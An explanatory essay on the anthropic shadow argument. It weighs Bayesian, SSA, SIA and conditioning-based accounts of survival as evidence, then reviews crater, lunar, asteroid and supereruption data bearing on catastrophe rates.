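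Thomas argues that Jack and Jill both know there were no fatal eruptions for the same reason, namely that the Earth has an nth inhabitant. This is a reply to the objection that Jack, unlike Jill, can know it without investigation because he would not otherwise be there. Jack is the nth inhabitant, but he had to learn this too, because before taking any evidence into account, he might have been Jill.

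A defender of the shadow could still insist that people should never treat their own existence as evidence. Crisford tests this idea with two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If surviving is no evidence of which gun they hold, the player should be willing to switch guns for the next round for a trivial reward. But a player who switches is sure to use the dangerous gun once, and so has about a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about one in two for a player who keeps the same gun. Jonas Moss, who had defended the shadow in the comments on Crisford's post, later withdrew his argument.

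Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, also count existence as evidence. In studying the abundance of life in the universe, they multiply the probability that a particular reasoner exists by the probability of being that reasoner among all observers. The first factor plays the same role as survival in Jack's case. The second depends on the size of the population, a dependence that Thomas's comparison of Jack and Jill is meant to avoid.

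### When selection does destroy evidence

Thomas accepts that selection can make a sample worthless, as it does for the person with the wide-meshed fishing net. But he points out that the usual version of that story assumes the size of the holes is unrelated to the fish in the water.

Suppose instead that somebody carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the lake, and that the person using it knows this. The large holes are now strong evidence that there are no small fish. The person could not have caught a small fish in either version, but learns almost nothing in the first. How much they learn depends on whether their having this particular net is connected with what lives in the lake.

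Thomas makes a similar change to the story of the ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. If the man had randomly picked ten young people on the diet, instead of seeking out people who were already 100, and all ten had lived to 100, their survival would be excellent evidence for the diet. In both versions, the final sample is ten centenarians with no fatal heart attacks.

Jack's planet resembles the second group of people, because his being there depends on P. The story would resemble the first if Jill had access to a huge number of planets, all with the same unknown P, and searched until she found one with survivors after eleven periods. She would find such a planet whether P was 1/11 or 1/2, so she would learn nothing about P from its having survivors. If she then learned that it had had one eruption, the evidence would favour 1/2 by 3.9 to 1, and the correction by a factor of 5.5 would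 be right.

The shadow argument describes a real mistake, which is to treat a planet picked for its survival as though it were picked at random. However, nobody picked the Earth for its survival. Defenders of the argument could reply that observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived, which amounts to the same selection. But the guest at a dinner with revolvers can also be offered a bet only while alive, and still learns something about the gun by surviving.

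### Choosing a rule in advance

Arguments about what survivors should believe can seem to make no progress, because the sides disagree about what survivors know. In 2023 Christopher King instead asked what rule people would choose for their future selves before a danger began. He argued that they would never choose one based on the anthropic shadow, even if they believed in it at the time.

His example is a deadly coin with the numbers zero and one on its sides. It is equally likely to be a harmless coin that always lands on zero or a fair coin that can land on either side. If it lands on one, the player dies and the game ends. Before each flip, the player states a probability p that the coin will land on one, and a friend of the player receives

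1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²)

points, where x is the number that comes up. This formula gives the best average score to players who state the probability correctly. The friend gets the points even if the player dies, so death does not spoil the reward.

Suppose 25,600 players, half with fair coins and half with harmless ones, each flip seven times. All 12,800 players with harmless coins will survive, along with, on average, 100 of those with fair coins. About 50 of these 12,900 survivors, or one in 258, will die on the next flip. A player who has seen seven zeros but thinks that survival reveals nothing will still give the fair coin a probability of 1/2, and will therefore put the chance of death on the next flip at 1/4.

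The best rule gives the same number. Seen from before the game, the expected score on the eighth flip is 1,000 times

(1/2) × (1 − p²) + (1/256) × (1 − p²/2 − (1 − p)²/2).

The first term covers the harmless coin, and the second covers a fair coin that has landed on 0 seven times. The sum is highest when p is 1/258. A player who plans to say 1/4 gives up about 30 points on that flip alone, and would change the plan at the start if allowed.

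King's more general argument replaces death with a state in which the player still exists but cannot act. This change does not affect what happens in the world, so the best plan must stay the same if every outcome keeps its value. The altered game involves no selection, because the player always continues to exist. If the best plan for that game includes no adjustment for an anthropic shadow, neither does the best plan for the original game.

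A player who wants only to stay alive may not care about points for a friend. *No Anthropic Evidence*, an earlier post by Vladimir Nesov, describes a game for such a player. A hidden fair coin decides whether a gun is loaded. In each round, the player may quit or toss another coin. On tails, the gun goes off if it is loaded, and otherwise the player goes free. On heads, the game continues. A player who quits has a 75% chance of being shot.

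The player's tosses don't depend on whether the gun is loaded, so after two heads it is still 50% likely to be loaded, and playing on until tails comes up is better than quitting. Someone who takes survival for granted would reason that if the gun is loaded, every living player must have thrown two heads, whereas if it is empty, only a quarter of living players would have. They would conclude that the gun is 80% likely to be loaded and quit, accepting a 75% risk of death instead. Over many games, people who reason this way die about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for those who always play on.

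Will Howard raised a worry about such decisions in the forum discussion of Thomas's paper. In his game, a player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and puts it back, and dies if the ball is red. After an unknown number of rounds, the player must choose between drawing once more and accepting a fixed 10% chance of death. Everyone who reaches this choice has drawn only green balls. If there have been many rounds, they will all conclude that red balls are rare and draw again, even if a fifth of the balls are red. Howard thought it irrational to follow a rule that leads to the same choice whatever the jar contains.

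A made-up example shows why the rule is still right. Suppose 20,000 people play, half with jars in which 5% of the balls are red and half with jars in which 25% are. After twenty rounds, about 3,585 people with the safer jars are alive, and about 32 with the more dangerous ones. If they all draw again, about 187 will die on average. If they all accept the fixed risk, about 362 will. The 32 people with the dangerous jars are wrong to draw again, but nobody can tell who they are, and a rule designed to protect them would lead to many more deaths among the others. Howard withdrew his objection after thinking it through and writing a simulation. He had missed that most of the surviving players have the safer jars, and that Bayes' rule already accounts for this.

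In all these games, somebody is alive at the start and can make a plan, but nobody was there to make one before the first supervolcanic eruption. King accepts that this limits his argument. A person cannot be accused of breaking an earlier plan if the selection happened before they existed. King also worries that an imagined self who chooses a rule before existing need not start with the same beliefs as the real one.

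The objection has less force for dangers that began within human memory. Somebody alive in October 1962 could have written down how they would revise their estimate of the risk of nuclear war after 62 years without one. A grandchild born in 1990 could not have made that plan in advance, but could read it and would have the same 62 years of evidence. To reject the plan, the grandchild would have to believe that the same evidence supports a different estimate because of when they were born. King calls a similar idea highly unnatural, and it is hard to see what could support it.

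The policy argument is therefore most convincing for recent, man-made dangers, which Ćirković and colleagues mostly left out, and least convincing for the impacts and eruptions they began with. For impacts and eruptions, the Bayesian reply has to rely on the claim that Jack and Jill should agree. People who reject that claim usually do so because they think learning which observer you are can be evidence about how many observers there are.

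## Where the answer depends on how observers are counted

When Jack learns that he is Jack, he gains a self-locating belief, a belief about who and when one is. Philosophers disagree about how such beliefs should affect a person's other beliefs, including beliefs about how many observers there are. Some of their theories produce an anthropic shadow, but only under particular conditions.

Most of the debate uses two assumptions. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in your reference class. SSA doesn't specify that class, which might contain all intelligent beings, all humans, or only the people alive today. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

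Both SSA and SIA start with a list of the possible histories of the universe, each with a prior probability. Under SSA, you multiply each prior by the fraction of the reference class who are in your situation. Under SIA, you multiply it by the number of people in your situation. The reference class drops out because SIA raises the weight of a history in proportion to the size of the class, and the random draw from the class then divides that weight by the same number, as Neal (2006) shows in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. This works for any class broad enough to include everyone who could have observed what you have.

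SIA has an awkward consequence, known as the presumptuous philosopher problem. Suppose one cosmological theory predicts ten trillion intelligent species and an equally well-supported rival predicts ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA must consider the first theory a trillion times more probable and keep believing it despite almost any experimental evidence against it.

### One planet

Suppose every inhabited planet faces one great danger. A billion people live on each planet before the danger, and another billion live there afterwards if the population survives. In a dangerous universe, each planet has a 99% chance of losing its people, while in a safe universe every population survives. You initially think the two universes are equally likely, and you know that you live after the danger.

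If there is only one inhabited planet, survival is 100 times as likely in the safe universe, so the ordinary Bayesian reply gives odds of 100 to 1 in its favour. SIA gives the same odds, because the expected number of survivors is a billion in the safe universe and ten million in the dangerous one.

SSA gives 100 to 1 as well. In any history where the planet comes through, half of all the people who ever live come after the danger. The fraction is the same in both universes, so it cancels. If you restrict the reference class to people who live after the danger, the fraction rises from a half to one, but it still cancels. (A history in which everyone dies has nobody in the restricted class, so it drops out.)

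Jessica Taylor found the same agreement in a model of the Cold War. She had expected SSA to support the shadow if there was only one inhabited world. In her model, the world's latent nuclear risk is equally likely to be high or low, and a cold war is equally likely to happen or not. If one happens, it causes extinction with probability 99% when the risk is high and 10% when it is low. A billion people live before the time of the cold war, and another billion live after it unless humanity goes extinct.

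Someone who knows they live after a cold war has two possibilities left. The world survived, and it was either high-risk, with a prior probability of 1/4 × 1%, or low-risk, with a prior probability of 1/4 × 90%. The odds are 90 to 1 in favor of low risk, so the probability of high latent risk falls from 50% to 1.1%. Under SIA it starts at 43.6%, because high-risk worlds have fewer people on average, but it also ends at 1.1%. Taylor explains that the two assumptions can disagree only when the remaining histories have different populations. Here, every remaining history contains two billion people.

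### Many planets with the same risk

A reader of Taylor's post objected that this changes if there are many planets that all share one risk level. The universe is then either dangerous everywhere or safe everywhere, but what happens on one planet doesn't affect the others. The table uses the 99% example and gives the odds in favour of the safe universe for someone who lives after the danger.

| Inhabited planets | SIA | SSA, all observers | SSA, only people after the danger |
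|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 10 | 100 to 1 | 55.4 to 1 | 10.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 100 to 1 | 51.0 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 to 1 | 50.5 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |

SIA restores the naive update in full however many planets there are, because the safe universe is always expected to contain 100 times as many survivors as the dangerous one.

In the last column, only the chance that the dangerous universe has no survivors counts against it. That chance is 99% with one planet, 0.99^100 (about 37%) with 100 planets, and less than one in 20,000 with 1,000. Once somebody is almost certain to survive, the class has members in both universes and all of them are survivors. The anthropic shadow is then at full strength: finding that you are a survivor is no evidence about which universe you are in, and the probability of the dangerous universe stays at 50%.

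Taylor accepted the result for the narrow class but thought that class was an odd choice. People who used it would learn nothing from having survived the last cold war, yet by default they would learn from surviving later ones. If the class includes all observers, the update in her example is smaller but still large. If 99 of 100 high-risk planets die and 10 of 100 low-risk ones do, the odds for low risk are about 48 to 1 instead of 90 to 1.

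Crisford had already reached the same conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He could get an anthropic shadow only by assuming that there are very many inhabited planets and that the reference class contains only observers at the same point in their planet's history as us. He did not object to the first assumption, but the second is unclear because nobody has said what "the same point" means for aliens. It could be 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began there, or 100,000 years after they acquired language.

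Bostrom proposed that anthropic conclusions are scientifically respectable only if they hold, within limits, under different choices of reference class. Crisford thinks the anthropic shadow fails this test. He compares it to the doomsday argument, which requires an unusually inclusive reference class, while the shadow requires an unusually exclusive one.

### The link to the doomsday argument

According to the doomsday argument, humanity's future will probably be short because we are early among humans. In an example from Thomas's *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), humanity has a 50% chance of dying out after 100 billion people and a 50% chance of dying out after 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, your chance of having that birth rank is one in 100 billion if humanity ends early and one in 100 quadrillion if it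 ends late. The evidence therefore favours an early end by a million to one.

The same effect explains why the third column of the table settles near 50 to 1. With 100 planets, one of which survives in the dangerous universe, that universe has 101 billion people and the safe one has 200 billion. Under SSA, the safe universe's larger population reduces the odds in its favour from 100 to 1 to 50.5 to 1 (100 × 101/200 = 50.5).

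The penalty grows if survivors have a long future. Suppose each surviving planet goes on to have many generations of a billion people, and you know that you belong to the first generation after the danger. With 100 planets and m such generations, the odds for the safe universe are

(100 + m) / (1 + m).

With ten generations, the odds are 10 to 1. With 100 they are about 2 to 1, and with 1,000 about 1.1 to 1. So a class of all observers can remove almost as much of the update as the narrow class does, provided the future is long enough and every planet shares the same risk. The update gets stronger again if the class also contains a large population whose size doesn't depend on the danger. In the original example, with one generation after the danger, adding 10,000 billion such observers to both universes brings the odds back to 99 to 1.

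Crisford noticed that the doomsday argument could make the underestimate worse, but he thought it wrong to call this an anthropic shadow. The discussion under Thomas's 2024 paper covered the same issue with smaller numbers. In one participant's example, a planet's risk of extinction between two periods is either 1/2 or 1/10, and the two are equally likely at first. If there is only one planet, someone who reaches the second period should give the higher risk a probability of 35.7% under both SSA and SIA. If two planets share the risk, the probability is still 35.7% under SIA but rises to 38.5% under SSA.

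Another participant replied that the extra 2.8 points are a remnant of the doomsday argument. Before the danger, SSA has already raised the probability of the higher risk, because a larger fraction of people live early in a universe where planets tend to die. Surviving the danger reverses only part of that increase. This participant didn't mind people calling the remnant a shadow, but thought the published case for the shadow had rested on a different idea, that the absence of catastrophes nobody could have observed calls for a smaller update than the absence of other events.

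That seems right historically, since Ćirković and colleagues don't mention reference classes. But it doesn't help someone who accepts SSA, because they still have to use the higher figure. Neal thinks they should give up SSA. Under the doomsday argument, our prospects of colonising the galaxy would depend on whether the other great apes belong in the reference class, and so perhaps on the latest research into whether apes can learn language. He regards the choice of class as an ethical judgement, if it is a judgement about anything, and sees no reason why it should affect factual beliefs.

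### Matching belief to known chances

SSA can also conflict with the known odds of a coin toss. In a case that goes back to Bostrom, God has created one person and will now toss a fair coin to decide whether to create a million more. If the reference class includes everyone, SSA implies that this person should be nearly certain, before the toss, that God won't create the others, because if they were going to exist, the person would probably have been one of them.

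Thomas bases his reply to the anthropic shadow on the ordinary answer of one half. He assumes that people who have ordinary knowledge of who they are should match their confidence in an event to its known chance. He uses this premise to step from the case of Jacob, who tosses a coin beside his dog, to that of Jill, who studies the Earth from Mars.

The last clause matters because of what Thomas calls a more radical starting point, in which Jacob knows a great deal about the world and knows that he is a person, but has no idea which person. He is about ten times as likely to turn out to be Jacob in a world of 10 people as in a world of 100, so learning "I am Jacob" favours the smaller world by that factor. If a coin toss affects how many people there are, Jacob's credence in the outcome can therefore match the coin's known chance either before or after he learns who he is, but not both.

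SSA in effect matches credence to the chance before updating, while Thomas matches it after updating and accepts whatever prior credence that requires. He thinks it would be unfortunate if people could not reason about an ordinary coin without first working out how the toss might affect the number of people who ever live.

The 2021 paper turns this into a formal principle. It applies when your evidence narrows you down to one person at one time in every possible world it leaves open. Your confidence in an event should then equal its known chance. For people whose evidence is less complete, Thomas derives a rule that, for any hypothesis H about the world, comes to

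confidence in H = chance of H × (expected number of people in your situation if H is true) / (expected number overall).

Thomas doesn't apply the rule to planets, but the rule gives a clear answer there without using a reference class. Suppose there are 100 planets and a fair coin decided whether the universe would be safe or dangerous. The safe universe has 100 billion survivors and the dangerous one has 1 billion, so the expected number of survivors is 50.5 billion. A survivor's confidence in the safe universe should be 1/2 × 100/50.5, or about 99%, which is odds of 100 to 1 again.

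The principle also blocks the doomsday argument. Once you know that you are the 70 billionth human, your confidence in an early end should equal its chance of one half. This implies that before you learned your birth rank, you must have been about a million to one confident that humanity would last. Thomas admits that this looks ridiculous, but so is the position of someone who has essentially no idea who or when they are. Nobody has ever been in that position, so the implication is only a small drawback.

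A second problem with the rule is harder to dismiss. A big enough universe may contain exact duplicates of you and your surroundings, so even excellent evidence can't establish which one you are. Suppose the 100 quadrillion people in the longer future consist of a million widely separated copies of the 100 billion in the shorter one. The rule then makes you extremely confident in the longer future, even if you know everything you could learn from telescopes. Thomas calls this the least satisfying part of his theory but accepts it. The result resembles the presumptuous philosopher's, though the rule covers only hypotheses with objective chances, and Thomas merely sketches how it might extend to rival scientific theories.

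People who reject the premise can still accept part of Thomas's argument. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that Jack and Jill agree with each other even under SSA, provided they use the same reference class and it doesn't treat them differently. SSA casts doubt only on whether they should both agree with Jacob.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal proposes full non-indexical conditioning to avoid both assumptions. Under this method, you condition on everything you remember, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories exists". You leave out the further fact that you are that person.

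Neal's paper appeared before Ćirković's, but his method is easy to apply to the planets. Each survivor has the same tiny chance of having exactly your memories. With 100 planets, the safe universe has 100 times as many survivors, so it is 100 times as likely to contain someone with your memories. Like SIA, the method therefore gives the full update and doesn't require choosing a reference class.

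An exception arises in a universe so vast that someone with your memories would almost certainly exist whether catastrophes were common or rare. Survival would then be no evidence about the risk, and the shadow would be complete. But no scientific experiment would provide evidence either, since someone in such a universe has seen every possible misleading result. The exception therefore does little to support the shadow, because it would make geology and astronomy useless too. Neal limits his method to universes too small for exact duplicates.

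Neal also argues against narrow reference classes, using the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads, and on two separate days if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. If her reference class contains only her own awakenings, then under SSA she should put the probability of heads at 1/2 when she wakes. Neal adds a Prince in the same room, whom the researchers wake on both days regardless of the result. If the Prince finds Beauty awake, he should put the probability of heads at 1/3, because she would be awake on one of his two days after heads and on both after tails. Beauty and the Prince therefore disagree, even though they have the same information and can talk to each other.

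The same test works for survivors, although Neal does not apply it to them. Suppose each of the 100 planets has a space station with a billion people who are safe from the danger. Someone on a station sees that the planet below still has people. This would be true at every station in the safe universe but at only one in 100 in the dangerous universe, so the odds for the safe universe are 100 to 1. The survivors on the planet get odds of 1 to 1 if their reference class includes only survivors. If the class includes everyone on the stations and the surviving planets, both groups get 50.5 to 1. A narrow class therefore makes people disagree about the same evidence because of where they live. It would be strange if our estimate of the risk from volcanoes depended on whether such stations exist, although a defender of the narrow class could point out that they don't.

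Neal mentioned a variant of his method that keeps the fact he leaves out, and Brewer and colleagues have now developed it as full indexical conditioning. It again multiplies two probabilities: that their imaginary reasoner, Alice, exists, and that a random draw from the reference class picks her. They don't discuss the anthropic shadow, but the method is simple to apply to it. With 100 planets, Alice is 100 times as likely to exist in the safe universe, but the draw is 200/101 times as likely to pick her in the dangerous one. The result is 50.5 to 1 in favor of the safe universe, the same as under SSA with all observers.

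If Alice draws only from survivors, the two factors cancel and she gets 1 to 1. Under a rule from Brewer and colleagues, this reference class is too small. They argue that the choice of class doesn't affect the substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. To find what share of people in the United Kingdom are Welsh, Alice needs a class that includes at least everyone in the United Kingdom. Similarly, to find what share of planets lose their people, she should include the people who lived on the planets that were lost.

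The rule doesn't specify how much larger the class should be. When survivors have a long future, including later generations lowers Alice's odds from about 50 to 1 to nearly 1 to 1, because the safe universe has many more people in those generations. Brewer and colleagues would presumably accept this result, since they accept the doomsday argument's penalty on large populations, a penalty that Neal's method doesn't impose.

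### The best case for the shadow

The simplest defence is to take one's own existence for granted, but Crisford's example of the two guns already counts against it. He also notes that the physical constants seem finely tuned for life, which many people regard as evidence that there are many universes. If our existence were never surprising, the fine-tuning would not be evidence of anything. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) examines a related argument, that the existence of life supports theories on which many histories are real. The paper accepts that only histories with life contain anyone to ask the question, but argues that this explains only why nobody should expect to observe a lifeless world. It does not settle whether the existence of life is evidence for those theories.

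A much better defence uses SSA and a large universe, and applies them to the hazards that Ćirković and colleagues had in mind. The examples so far have included a billion people who lived before the danger. But most of the large impacts and eruptions in the Earth's past happened long before there were any observers. If such an event ends life on a planet, that planet never has observers, so every observer is a survivor. The broad class of all observers then has the same members as the narrow class of survivors, so nobody can accuse the defender of choosing the narrow class to suit the argument.

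With many planets, the odds between the dangerous and safe universes are now 1 to 1 under SSA, even with the broadest class. Full indexical conditioning gives the same result. Brewer and colleagues themselves consider a universe with N habitable sites, each with a probability x of producing observers. They find that Alice's existence supports a given value of x in proportion to

1 − (1 − x)^N.

If N is a million, her existence is strong evidence against values of x far below one in a million, but it hardly distinguishes 1% from 100%. They ask how often life and observers arise, and don't include in x the chance of escaping catastrophe for long enough. If x does include that chance, their formula yields the anthropic shadow.

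The defender can add that astronomers already reason this way. There are a great many planets, and observers evolve on the suitable ones, so astronomers don't infer from the Earth's comfortable distance from the Sun that most planets orbit their stars at such a distance. A long period without a sterilising impact could be another condition that makes a planet suitable.

On this view, even the factor of 5.5 applies again. If eleven periods must pass before observers can evolve, many planets in a large universe will survive them even if P is 1/2. Jack therefore has to treat his planet as one selected for its survival, so that survival is no evidence about P. His only remaining evidence is the frequency of eruptions in his record, which favours 1/2 over 1/11.

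The defence is weaker for nuclear war, since the people who lived before 1945 were observers too. One reader of Taylor's post suggested counting only people who think about anthropic questions, most of whom began doing so after the Cold War. Otherwise the defender has to rely on a long future and the doomsday argument. Either way, the defence also requires many other civilisations that face the same nuclear risk as ours.

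Even for impacts and eruptions, the defence works only if you accept SSA or something like it. Under SIA, Neal's method and Thomas's principle, the update is still 100 to 1. The defence also requires every planet to have the same catastrophe rate. Suppose instead that a universe has 100 dangerous planets and 100 safe ones, and you don't know which kind yours is. About one dangerous planet and all 100 safe ones will have observers, so even under SSA with the narrowest reference class, the odds are 100 to 1 that your planet is safe.

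How often a planet has supereruptions depends on its interior, and how often it is hit depends on the asteroids and comets around its star. Much of the uncertainty about these rates on Earth is therefore local, and Earth's survival is ordinary evidence about that local part on every theory considered here. If SSA is correct, the anthropic shadow affects only the uncertainty that all planets share, such as whether an unknown law of physics makes some catastrophe common everywhere.

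## Impact craters and other traces of past disasters

If selection has removed large recent disasters from the Earth's record, geologists might be able to see the gap. Ćirković and colleagues looked for one in the Earth Impact Database, a catalogue of known craters, as it stood in 2010. They plotted crater size against age. The upper right corner of the plot, where large recent craters would appear, is almost empty. The one clear exception is Chicxulub in Mexico, left by the impact 65 million years ago.

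The paper offers the plot only as a possible illustration of the shadow, and notes that many of the ages are poorly known. An empty corner of the plot is evidence of a shadow only if we would expect more points there without one.

### Too few large craters

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader plotted the database again. The first plots had errors because the database gives many ages as ranges or limits. After fixing them, the reader saw no sign of a shadow in the record as a whole or in the last three million years. There was a mild hint of one in the period since Chicxulub, where the biggest craters get smaller towards the present, but it came mostly from three craters.

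One version of these plots used logarithmic scales, and another reader objected that such scales produce a downward slope by themselves. On a logarithmic time axis, the period from 1 to 10 million years ago is as wide as the period from 100 million to 1 billion, which is 100 times as long. Suppose craters above a certain size form at a constant average rate of one every two million years. About 450 will date from the older period but only four or five from the recent one, and probably none from the last million years. Larger craters are rarer, so the most recent large one is likely to be older. The first reader accepted the objection and returned to a linear time axis, which the 2010 plot also seems to have used.

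An ordinary axis removes the artificial slope, but large impacts are so rare that a short recent period will usually contain none. Seed Daily's *Where Have All The Craters Gone?* (2014) gives an estimate of more than 80 impacts in the last 3.5 billion years by bodies larger than the one that killed the dinosaurs. At that rate, about one every 44 million years, the chance of having none is about 98% for the last million years and about 80% for the last 10 million. The true chances are probably higher, because impacts were more frequent early on. The corner for large, recent impacts would therefore be nearly empty even if impacts never removed observers.

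At the old end of the plot, the slope also depends heavily on two very large craters, Vredefort in South Africa and Sudbury in Canada, both about two billion years old. *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic* (Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues, 2019) describes them as exceptions to an almost complete absence of craters older than 650 million years. Ice sheets that covered most of the planet around that time may have scraped kilometres of rock off the continents, leaving only very deep craters. Erosion thus produces a pattern that looks like an anthropic shadow, because it leaves mainly large craters among the oldest while small ones are still common among the youngest.

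More fieldwork is unlikely to settle the matter. The study that estimated 80 impacts predicts that only about four of the craters could still exist, and Gardner, in *Few, if any, big impact craters remain to be discovered on Earth*, reports that geologists have probably found nearly all the big ones. Lagain, Kreslavsky and colleagues (2021), in *Has the impact flux of small and large asteroids varied through time*, count about 200 confirmed craters of all sizes. Geologists have searched some regions much harder than others, and can date a crater precisely only if it contains suitable rock. Lagain and colleagues think that trying to work out the history of large impacts from the Earth's craters alone "seems to be doomed to failure".

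### The Moon and Mars as controls

A better test compares the Earth with places such as the Moon, whose craters would be there whether or not anyone survived on Earth. The same population of asteroids strikes both. If selection has removed large recent impacts from our record, the Earth should have fewer of them than the Moon's craters imply.

Ćirković and colleagues judged this comparison impractical in 2010. Nobody could precisely date a large set of lunar craters, and most of the large ones came from the Late Heavy Bombardment, a burst of impacts about 3.9 billion years ago that is a poor guide to normal times. Scientists could instead extrapolate from the sizes of smaller craters without dating them, but the team did not know at what size to start. Sizes alone also give only an average over time, which could mislead if the number of asteroids has varied.

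Mazrouei and colleagues have since largely answered the complaint about dating. A large impact throws out boulders, which stay warm through the lunar night while the surrounding dust cools, and which break down over about a billion years. Researchers can therefore estimate a crater's age by measuring how rocky its surroundings are with an infrared instrument in lunar orbit, once they have calibrated the method on craters of known age. Mazrouei and colleagues had only nine such craters for calibration, but used them to date 111 craters at least 10 kilometres across.

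They then compared the lunar craters with the 38 known craters on Earth that are at least 20 kilometres across. The two bodies had very similar distributions of crater sizes and ages. On the Moon, they found no relation between a crater's size and its age. Both records suggested that the impact rate rose about 290 million years ago, by a factor of 2.6 (95% interval 1.7 to 4.7).

The increase is disputed. Hergarten, Wulf and Kenkmann published a critical comment in the same year, and Lagain and colleagues argue that the apparent increase may come from the uncertain calibration of the lunar ages. They dated 521 Martian craters more than 20 kilometres across by counting the smaller craters on the debris around each one, and concluded that the impact rate has most likely been constant for 600 million years. This dispute is about why the Earth has relatively few older craters. Neither study reports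 the shortage of recent craters that the anthropic shadow predicts.

The comparison with the Moon is still weak for the largest impacts, where the anthropic shadow should be strongest. An asteroid only about a kilometre across can make a 20-kilometre crater, but it is far too small to have ended our line of descent. Much larger asteroids rarely hit the Moon because it is a small target. *Number of near-Earth objects and formation of lunar craters* (2020) assumes that a near-Earth object is 22 times as likely to hit the Earth as the Moon. An impact that happens once in 44 million years on Earth would then happen about once in a billion years on the Moon, so we can learn almost nothing from the absence of a recent lunar example. Scientists still have to extrapolate from smaller craters, as they did in 2010.

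Views of the Late Heavy Bombardment have changed too. *Cataclysm no more* (2017) describes a shift in opinion from a sudden spike to a longer bombardment, lasting from about 4.2 to 3.5 billion years ago. Yue, Gou and Gregory use samples from China's Chang'e-6 mission to argue, in *Collapse of the Lunar Late Heavy Bombardment hypothesis*, that there was no spike, only a rapid decline. On either account, the largest craters are a poor guide to normal times, because most large craters are very old and impacts were much more frequent then. A 2025 review by Fernández, *The depletion of the asteroid belt and the impact history*, puts the lunar cratering rate 3.8 billion years ago at 150 to 200 times today's. The remedy is to date younger craters individually.

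The worry that the impact rate varies over time has become more serious. Xie and Li (2026), in *A possible impact lull in the middle of the Eratosthenian period*, estimate that over the last 3.75 billion years, lunar craters at least a kilometre across typically formed at a rate of 6.5 per 10,000 square kilometres per billion years, or about one every 40,000 years across the whole Moon. But the plain where Chang'e-6 landed, which is 2.8 billion years old, has no more craters than the Chang'e-5 site, which is 2 billion years old. Xie and Li infer that the rate fell to a tenth of its typical value or less between 2.8 and 2 billion years ago. They concede it is entirely possible that the rock at the Chang'e-5 site is instead about 30% weaker, so that the same asteroids made bigger craters there.

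### Counting the asteroids themselves

People can estimate the risk of an impact in the next century without relying on craters, by counting the asteroids whose orbits bring them near the Earth. Fernández lists four that are more than 10 kilometres across, the largest being Ganymed at about 38 kilometres, and gives an estimate of 150 between about 2 and 10 kilometres. NASA has for some years estimated that about 95% of kilometre-sized near-Earth asteroids have been found, and the missing ones are mostly at the small end of that range.

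These counts would correct the crater record if it were misleading. If the Earth had escaped large impacts by extraordinary luck, in a part of space full of large asteroids, telescopes would still show the asteroids. The anthropic shadow can therefore now hide very little of the asteroid hazard. Ćirković and colleagues accept in a footnote that direct searches now matter more than craters for estimating the hazard, though they leave open a faint possibility that a population of large dark objects has escaped notice. Comets on very long orbits are a better reason for caution, since astronomers can't catalogue them until they approach the Sun.

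### Very large eruptions

Volcanoes are a harder case than impacts because nobody has a comparable record from beyond the Earth. The Moon, Mars and Venus have interiors unlike the Earth's, so their eruptions are a poor guide to ours. Geologists can map where eruptions start, but they can't survey the magma below the way astronomers survey the sky.

The geological record now suggests that supereruptions, which throw out at least a trillion tonnes of material, are more frequent than scientists used to think. Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated in 2018 that they happen about once every 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years. An earlier estimate was once every 45,000 to 714,000 years. The difference comes from better data and allowing for old eruptions that geologists have missed, not from correcting for the anthropic shadow.

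If the new figure is right, our species has lived through about 12 supereruptions in 200,000 years. If each had carried a 50% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving all 12 would have been about one in 4,000. At 5% each, it would have been 54%. Our survival therefore suggests that the chance of extinction per eruption is low. If it is 5%, the overconfidence factor can't exceed about 1.05.

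Most researchers now doubt that the Toba eruption nearly ended the human species. In 2010, Ćirković and colleagues called it perhaps the one existential catastrophe that had almost happened, based on the hypothesis that it caused a population crash. Later excavations have found little support for such a crash. In 2018, Eugene Smith and colleagues identified volcanic glass from Toba at two sites on the South African coast where people kept living during and after the eruption. Chad Yost and colleagues found no sign of a volcanic winter in sediments from Lake Malawi. In 2024, John Kappelman and colleagues reported that people at a site in Ethiopia stayed through the drier conditions around the time of the eruption and ate more fish. The eruption may still have been disastrous for people living closer to it.

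That leaves much larger volcanic episodes, such as the one in Siberia that may have caused the mass extinction about 251 million years ago. The Earth has had too few of these to establish a reliable rate, and other planets can't provide more cases. Estimates of the risk have to rely on our survival and a sparse record, so the earlier dispute about how to use this evidence matters most here.

### Is a lucky world a fragile one?

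In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) instead concludes from the anthropic shadow that survivors may live in a world where a catastrophe is long overdue and a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. He calls this anthropic fragility. He thinks a natural catastrophe is probably still millions of years away, even if the survivors have been very lucky.

The claim applies only to hazards where some quantity has been building up towards a threshold, people can push it further, and they don't know where the threshold is. Turchin excludes asteroid impacts because human activity doesn't make them more likely. He thinks deep drilling could conceivably trigger a very large eruption, though this is unlikely at present. His main concern is runaway warming. The Earth has been up to 15°C warmer than today, and he cites a model in which a much hotter stable climate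 lies about 45°C above the present one. A naive reading would put the tipping point somewhere between these figures. Turchin divides both by ten to allow for the shadow, and gets 1.5°C to 4.5°C.

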